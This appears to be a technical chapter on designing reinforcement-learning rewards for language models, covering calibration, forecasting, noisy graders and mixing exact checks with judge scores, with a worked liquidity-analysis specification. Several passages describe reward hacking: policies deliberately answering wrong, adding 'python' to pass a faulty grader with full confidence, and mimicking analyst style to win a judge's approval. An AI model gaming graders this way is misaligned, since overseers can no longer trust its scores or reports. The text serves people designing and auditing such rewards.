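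Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the policy's calibration error on HotpotQA rose to 0.09, while adding an analysis to the correctness-only policy lowered its error only to 0.34. In mathematics, the Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at nearly the same accuracy. But on unfamiliar datasets the policy was still overconfident and sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

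### How later work changes the picture

Tan and colleagues tested the same reward on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of correctness-only training at every level of difficulty. They also tried larger Brier penalties. Doubling the penalty makes the average reward for an honest answer p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A wrong answer with zero confidence receives 0, so the policy gets more reward by answering hard questions wrong. The table gives the policy's accuracy on the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

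| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the policy gave up most often on the hard questions, as the formula predicts, sometimes answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but dropped little on the other, even on hard problems, so a policy does not always learn the behavior that a bad incentive rewards.

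A sound incentive doesn't guarantee good training either. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards meets all their conditions but penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. The model trained with that reward solved 33% of the easier problems in the first mathematics set, compared with 53% for the model rewarded only for correctness.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies another obstacle, which is that the policy learns only from the confidence values it writes. If it writes 95% in all eight responses, none can earn a higher reward for 70%. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends Damani and colleagues' method by also using the confidence that the policy states during its reasoning.

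Rewards can also favor confidence regardless of accuracy. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting, and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

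That result falls short of the collapse in the paper's title. But it doesn't show that calibration is safe from such rewards, because the training was short and the model already tended to correct the planted answers before training. Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities of the options A to D, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have claimed more certainty in words.

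### Forecasts, where the answer comes later

When the question is about a future event, the outcome becomes the reference. A designer can ask for the probability that the company misses a debt payment within 90 days, wait, and apply the Brier score. This reward needs no correctness term, because the policy can't choose an easier event. It does need one if the policy names its own answer, such as who will be the next finance director. For open-ended forecasts, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a score with a correctness term, equal to Damani and colleagues' reward minus 1.

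*FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on live prediction questions and gives the reward once the outcome is known. An agent that fails to give a valid probability gets −1, the same as one that is completely confident in the wrong outcome. The paper reports that a model's predictions improved over eight consecutive days of training, with each day's version tested on the same 500 questions.

Past events give faster feedback, but the answer can leak. The model may have read about the missed payment in its original training data, or a search tool may return an article from the following week. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that its reward favors honest forecasts only if the policy has no information about the outcome beyond what was available on the forecast date. If the answer leaks, the model can earn nearly full reward by looking it up and forecasting 99%.

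A single outcome is also weak evidence about a probability. If a company with a 4% risk of missing a payment misses it, a response of 60% scores much better than one of 4%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns that rewards based on a single outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalizes that outcome. The luck should average out over many questions, but normalizing rewards by the group's standard deviation can prevent this.

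Suppose events of a certain kind happen 80% of the time, and half of each group forecasts 0.95 while the other half forecasts 0.80. The 0.95 forecasts score 0.0375 higher when the event happens and 0.2625 lower when it doesn't, so the honest 0.80 forecasts get a higher average reward. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the better half +1 and the worse half −1 regardless of the margin. The 0.95 forecasts then get +1 80% of the time, and the policy learns to be overconfident. Tan and colleagues leave out the division.

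The choice among proper scores also matters, though less. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B with five such scores to forecast news events 7 to 90 days ahead. The version trained on the Brier score got the best Brier score and was best at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The version trained on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, had the lowest calibration error.

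### Calibrated to a faulty grader

All these rewards use the grader's verdict in place of the truth. Suppose a grader has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, with errors at random. A response that is right with probability p passes with probability

$$0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.7\,p$$

The Brier score rewards the policy for reporting its chance of passing. If the policy is right 90% of the time, its chance of passing is 0.73, so it scores best on average by reporting 0.73.

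| True probability of being right | Best report | Average points for answering, threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.80 | +0.2 |

The policy is overconfident when its answer is probably wrong and underconfident when it is probably right. With a threshold of 0.75, it answers only when its answer is more than about 93% likely to be correct. At 90% it abstains, although answering would earn an average of 0.6 points with a perfect grader. With a threshold of 0.9, it would never answer, because even a certainly correct response passes only 80% of the time. The policy will look perfectly calibrated if the developer checks it with the same grader.

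Known error rates can undo this in two ways. The simpler is to leave training alone and convert the reports afterward: (0.73 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.9. The other is to correct the reward, which also repairs the decision to abstain. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give the formula. If S₁ is the score for a right answer and S₀ the score for a wrong one, the policy should receive

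$$\text{pass: } \frac{(1-\text{FPR})\,S_1 - \text{FNR}\,S_0}{J}, \qquad \text{failure: } \frac{(1-\text{FNR})\,S_0 - \text{FPR}\,S_1}{J}$$

With S₁ = 1 and S₀ = −3, a pass earns (0.9 + 0.6)/0.7 = 2.14 points and a failure loses (2.4 + 0.1)/0.7 = 3.57. A policy that is right 90% of the time then averages 0.73 × 2.14 − 0.27 × 3.57 = 0.6, which matches the intended 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3. Only the ratio of the failure penalty to the pass reward affects when to abstain, so the designer could also keep 1 point for a pass and deduct 1.67 for a failure instead of 3.

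This is the backward correction from earlier, applied to a score that depends on the policy's confidence. GRPO's normalization cancels the correction for a plain pass or fail, but not here, because abstaining still earns 0 while the other two scores change by different factors. Cai and colleagues injected errors at these rates, and their corrected runs stayed close to a run without errors when models had eight attempts per problem. However, they measured problems solved, not stated confidence.

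Errors in the estimated rates carry over to the converted confidence. If the false-negative rate is really 0.25, a policy that is right 90% of the time reports 0.685, which converts to 84%. The errors are larger when the rates differ between kinds of question. Suppose the grader rejects 5% of correct ratios and 35% of correct explanations, for an average of 20%. A policy that is right 90% of the time on both reports 0.865 for ratios and 0.595 for explanations, which convert to 109% and 71%. Plesner and colleagues note that errors by model-based graders are neither uniform nor independent, so using a single pair of rates will often produce errors of this kind.

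An exploitable error in the grader is even worse, because the policy will state its highest confidence on wrong answers that exploit it. For example, if the grader accepts any response containing "python", the policy can earn the full reward of 1 by adding that word to a wrong sum and claiming 100% confidence.

### When only judgment is available

For a question such as whether the company's liquidity is adequate, the policy learns to predict the judge's verdict. If the judge approves 90% of responses that sound like an analyst's, the policy earns the most reward by sounding like an analyst and reporting 0.9 confidence, even though that confidence may have little to do with the company's liquidity.

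*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that the judge should be calibrated first and stay calibrated as the policy changes. It notes that the probabilities judges assign to their verdicts are badly overconfident. A calibrated judge would help because the developer could score the policy against the judge's probability instead of a pass or fail. But calibrating the judge requires some responses whose correctness is known, and an open question has none. The developer can use a panel of analysts instead. A report of 0.7 then means that about 70% of such analysts would approve, which is useful if readers don't mistake it for a 70% chance that the company can pay its bills.

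Liu and Chen show that a designer can sometimes estimate error rates without knowing any true answers, by measuring how often three people give the same answer. Scores based on this method came close to the true Brier scores in a human forecasting competition. The method requires the three people's errors to be independent for any given true answer, and leading judge models share too many errors to meet this requirement.

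The designer can avoid using a judge by asking the policy for the probability that the company will miss a payment within a year. But a company may pay on time only through luck, so the policy would be calibrated about missed payments, not adequacy.

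## Combining exact checks and judged criteria in one reward

A program can check a stated current ratio against the accounts, but a judge has to assess whether the response's view of the company's liquidity is sound. GRPO gives each response a single advantage, so the developer must decide how to combine the two scores. She can add them, give credit for the judged part only when the check passes, or put both on a common scale before adding them. She can also use separate prompts for each grader.

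### Adding the scores

Suppose four responses get the scores below. The last column multiplies the judge's score by the result of the check, so a response with the wrong ratio gets a reward of zero.

| Response | Ratio check | Judge | Sum, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Sum, equal weights | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0 |
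| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 |

With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, C has a higher advantage than A (+0.26 compared with +0.04), although C's ratio is wrong. With equal weights, A's advantage is +0.53 and C's is −0.36.

Adding the two parts assumes that they can make up for each other at a fixed rate. The check needs more than a third of the total weight for A to score higher than C, and more than half for a right ratio to score higher than a wrong one whatever the judge's scores.

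Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a weighted sum of this kind for open-ended science questions, combining a check of the final answer with an average of 14.5 rubric items per question. They give the answer a "dominant" weight and write that partial credit on the rubric cannot compensate for a wrong answer. This is true only if the answer counts for more than all the rubric items together.

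Even a large weight on the check has no effect when every response in the group gets the same result from it. If all the ratios are right, or all are wrong, the rewards differ only in the judge's scores. When all are wrong, the policy learns to write opinions that score higher even though they rest on a wrong ratio. When all are right, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, judge scores of 0.4 and 0.8 become rewards of 0.94 and 0.98, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the small weight. A low weight on the judge therefore gives little protection once the policy reliably gets the ratio right and begins to exploit the judge.

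Changing the weights can also have little effect even when both parts of the reward still vary. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Both are exact checks, but the length limit is much easier to meet. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME problems by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly weakened the model's adherence to the limit.

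### Paying for quality only when the check passes

A gate removes the trade between the parts. If c is the check's verdict and q the judge's score, the simplest gate gives c × q. Under this rule, a right ratio with a judge score of 0 earns no more than a wrong ratio, so it is usually better to reward the check as well:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,q$$

The four responses then earn 0.70, 0.90, 0 and 0. Liu and colleagues tested the same structure by giving the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows the results on AIME, with and without a method that normalizes each reward separately.

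| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Sum, separate normalization | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gate, separate normalization | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Training on the sum made the policy's answers shorter but less accurate, and the gate recovered some of the lost accuracy by allowing more long answers. But that gain was on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, and under ordinary GRPO the gate didn't raise accuracy on any of the other four benchmarks. With separate normalization, the gate raised accuracy on two of those four, left it unchanged on one and slightly lowered it on the last.

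The rubric survey by Chen and colleagues describes a similar design, LongTraceRL, which gives rubric credit for intermediate reasoning only to responses with correct answers. This lets the reward distinguish good reasoning from bad without encouraging the policy to guess.

### When a gate is wrong

Using a gate assumes that the check almost never rejects a good response and that the judged part is worthless without a pass. Response C may violate the first assumption. Suppose its ratio is 1.373 because it excludes the restricted cash and explains why, while the answer key lists only 1.497. It may then be the most careful of the four responses. Wrongly rejecting it lowers its reward by 0.50 points with equal weights and by 0.95 points with the gate. Under the gate, the policy learns to stop mentioning the restriction.

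A checker that often rejects correct answers causes the same problem on a larger scale. On general science questions, the rule-based checkers described earlier accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. If such a checker gated the judged score, roughly half of the correct responses would also lose their judged credit. These checkers tend to reject particular kinds of answer, so the policy would get no credit for meeting the judged criteria when it wrote those kinds.

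Gates also leave hard prompts without a training signal. If the policy gets the ratio right 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight responses contain no pass (0.9⁸), and the policy learns nothing about liquidity from those groups.

A soft gate reduces the judged credit after a failed check without removing it. If 40% of that credit remains, C earns 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. A soft gate suits a checker with a moderate false-negative rate, or a task where a sound discussion is useful despite an arithmetic slip. When the problem is the definition, stating it in the prompt is better than softening the gate.

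### Normalizing each part separately

In a sum, a part's influence depends on its spread as well as its weight. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, notes that a reward with a high variance can dominate the advantage even when the designer gave other rewards substantial weight. Liu and colleagues therefore normalize each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

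They then rescale the results across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

The paper's argument starts from a group of two responses and two checks. If one response fails both checks and the other passes one, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the second response passes both checks, the advantages are still −1 and +1, although the difference in quality is larger. Separate normalization gives −2 and +2 in that case. In another of the paper's examples, separate normalization doesn't distinguish the responses, although the paper says it should. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one check and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so the two sets of advantages are equal and opposite, and they cancel when the checks have equal weights.

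In an experiment on calling software tools, one reward graded the correctness of the call and the other graded its format. Normalizing the two rewards separately raised a small model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted responses from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. Dropping only the division by the standard deviation resulted in 0% correctly formatted responses.

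Both of those rewards were exact. When one comes from a judge, separate normalization can give the judge too much influence. For the four liquidity responses, the check has a standard deviation of 0.50 and the judge's scores have one of 0.25. Normalizing them separately doubles the judge's influence relative to the check, and with equal weights A and C end up almost tied, at +0.22 and +0.18. The result would be the same if the judge had scored the responses 0.58, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.57, even though such small differences might be only noise. Separate normalization treats a typical difference in either score as equally important, regardless of which score is better linked to the truth.

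### Separate prompts for each grader

If some prompts have only an exact check and others only a judge, the two kinds of score are never compared within a group, so their scales don't matter. The developer sets the balance by choosing how many prompts of each kind to include. Chen, Lin and colleagues divided about a million science questions this way, into 461,000 that rules can check and 545,000 that are open-ended. They dropped open-ended mathematics questions because these were mostly proofs and led to overlong responses.

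The survey by Chen and colleagues cites this work as finding that combining the two kinds of reward works better than using either alone. The trained 4-billion-parameter model did well, scoring 63.2 on GPQA-Diamond and 32.4 on a version without answer options. But the fine-tuning data and the order of the questions also changed, so those scores don't show how much mixing rewards helped.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the choice of prompts and graders. The table shows length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests.

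| Training prompts | Exact or reference-based verifier | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | not reported | 54.0 |
| Chat only | not applicable | 61.2 |

Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3. Training with a verifier therefore did little for open-ended quality, and a developer who wants it has to reward it on suitable prompts. A language model grades AlpacaEval, so part of the reward model's advantage may come from both models giving high scores to similar responses. On mathematics prompts, the choice of grader made little difference to either kind of task.

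Separate prompts work poorly for the liquidity task. Training would cover ratios on some prompts and opinions on others, so nothing would penalize a persuasive opinion based on a wrong ratio.

Aggarwal and colleagues train one language model to do all the grading, rather than using several graders. The model first learns to judge from tasks with verifiable answers, then compares the policy's responses on every kind of task. They report better results than with either rule-based verifiers or ordinary preference models. The approach assumes that skill in judging checkable answers transfers to answers that can't be checked, and it doesn't use exact checks even where they are available.

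### What studies of mixed rewards found

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses either a program or a judge to grade each criterion for answers to questions about images. When a criterion has a definite value, such as a time or a position, a language model copies that value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. A judge grades the other criteria against a written reference. The judge doesn't see the image, because it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it. Programs made the comparison for 61% of the criteria in a test set of 1,000 questions.

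The reward is a weighted sum of the criterion scores, but a response earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This rule applies whether an exact check or a judge grades the criterion, so a judge's mistake can reduce the whole reward to zero.

They also stretch each criterion's scores within the group before applying the gate. If all responses pass a criterion comfortably, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. If this rule is followed literally, a response that scores 0.97 on two essential criteria can earn no reward, because if both scores are the lowest in the group, each becomes a partial pass of 0.5.

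Despite this, the mixed reward did better on average than checking only the final answer. A 30-billion-parameter model that started at 73.5 reached the following averages across 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Final answer only | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

With the DeepVision data, the mixed reward's average includes worse results on six of the 15 benchmarks. On DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, the score fell from 80.0 to 76.4. For both methods, Yu and colleagues chose the saved model with the highest average on these same benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

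They also built 1,000 bad responses to test the grader. The table shows how often the grader wrongly gave credit, with and without programs making the comparisons.

| Bad response | With programs | Without programs |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

On ordinary responses, accuracy was about 95% for both the criteria with programs and the judged ones. On responses written to fool the grader, the error rate was 21.4% for the criteria with programs and 13.7% for the judged ones, a difference that a routine audit would have missed. The two groups contain different criteria, so this doesn't show that judges are safer. But an exact comparison is only as reliable as the model that extracts the value being compared.

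In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds better documents. The exact part of the reward measures how high the passages containing the answer rank. Two soft gates reduce this score to as little as 40% of its value if the rewrite drops the question's key words, and to as little as 50% if the rewrite is badly formed. For the judged part, experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the question's meaning, for a judge to apply.

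| Reward | Answer found in top 3 | Groups with any difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.91% | none |
| Pass or fail on the search result | 67.96% | 6.5% |
| Graded search result only | 71.94% | 41.4% |
| 15% rubric | 74.00% | 44.6% |
| 30% rubric | 73.62% | 43.9% |
| 45% rubric | 73.92% | 44.1% |

The paper reports a gain of up to 6% over a pass-or-fail reward, but the model trained with that reward did worse than not rewriting the question at all. Compared with no rewriting, the gain is about 2 points. All three mixtures gave similar results, so the gain is unlikely to be luck in one run. Two judges not used in training also preferred the answers produced with the mixed reward.

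### Whether the exact part suffers

In this search experiment, adding a judged score improved the result that a program measures. The criteria described steps toward that result, since a rewrite that keeps the important names is more likely to find the right document. The rubrics for image questions probably helped similarly, by rewarding correct observations on the way to the answer.

Accuracy on the exact check can fall when the other part of the reward is easier to satisfy and competes with it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on a plain sum of correctness and length rewards left all three models 5 to 9 points less accurate on AIME than before training. The length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. A judge's preferences can compete with correctness in the same way. In the Tülu 3 runs, adding a learned reward model's scores lowered accuracy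 on grade-school mathematics.

In the liquidity task, the ratio is unlikely to become much less accurate, because calculating it takes one division and doesn't interfere with writing a good discussion. The greater risk is to facts that no program checks. A policy could calculate the ratio correctly every time and still learn to invent causes that make its analysis more convincing. The reward below therefore also checks other figures and treats invented causes separately.

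### A specification for the liquidity task

The prompt contains two balance sheets, the notes to the accounts and the company's debt schedule. The model must report the current ratio in a box, to three decimals, using the balance sheet's definition. It may discuss an adjusted ratio outside the box if it names the adjustment. Fixing the definition in the prompt settles the dispute over restricted cash before grading begins.

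The error rates and limits in the table are planning figures, and the developer should replace them with results from an audit.

| Criterion | Reference and grader | Expected errors | If the grader is unsure | Stop the run if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c: the boxed ratio is within 0.005 of 1.497 | Balance sheet; program | Rejects up to 2% of right answers; accepts right numbers from faulty reasoning | A model copies out the number without seeing the reference; if there is none, the response fails | The pass rate on 1,000 held-out companies falls 3 points below its best |
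| f: share of three figures that are right (rise in inventories, restricted cash, debt due within 90 days) | Accounts and debt schedule; a model copies the figures, a program compares them | Misreads up to 5% of figures | A missing figure counts as wrong | An audit finds more than 10% misread |
| s: the response gives no cause for the inventory build-up that the filings do not mention | Filings; judge | Misses one invented cause in five | A stronger judge decides; if it is also unsure, the criterion is dropped for the whole group | More than one in ten audited passes contains an invented cause |
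| v: the conclusion follows from the figures under a written standard | No reference beforehand; judge calibrated on a panel of analysts | Differs from the panel's majority one time in five; favors long, fluent answers | The probability stands, so divided opinion scores about 0.5 | The judge's average rises while the analysts' approval of new responses falls |

The judge gives s and v as probabilities, and the reward is

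$$R = 0.4\,c + 0.2\,f + 0.4\,c\,s\,v$$

Because s is multiplied by v, a good conclusion cannot make up for an invented cause. The gate applies only to the judged part, so the policy can still learn from the other figures when every ratio in the group is wrong. If the four responses from the start of the section get those figures right, and the judge's scores in the table are used as s × v, the responses receive rewards of 0.76, 0.92, 0.20 and 0.20.

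Training skips any group whose rewards differ by less than 0.05, so that tiny differences between judge scores don't become full-sized advantages.

Every 100 steps, the developer also tests the policy on 500 past companies whose later payment records she has, using accounts from after the model's training data ends. The policy should call liquidity inadequate more often for companies that later missed a payment than for those that paid. If that difference shrinks over several tests while the reward rises, she stops the run, even if no limit in the table has been reached. She returns to the last model from before the decline and has analysts read the policy's newer responses to find which criterion rewards the wrong thing.
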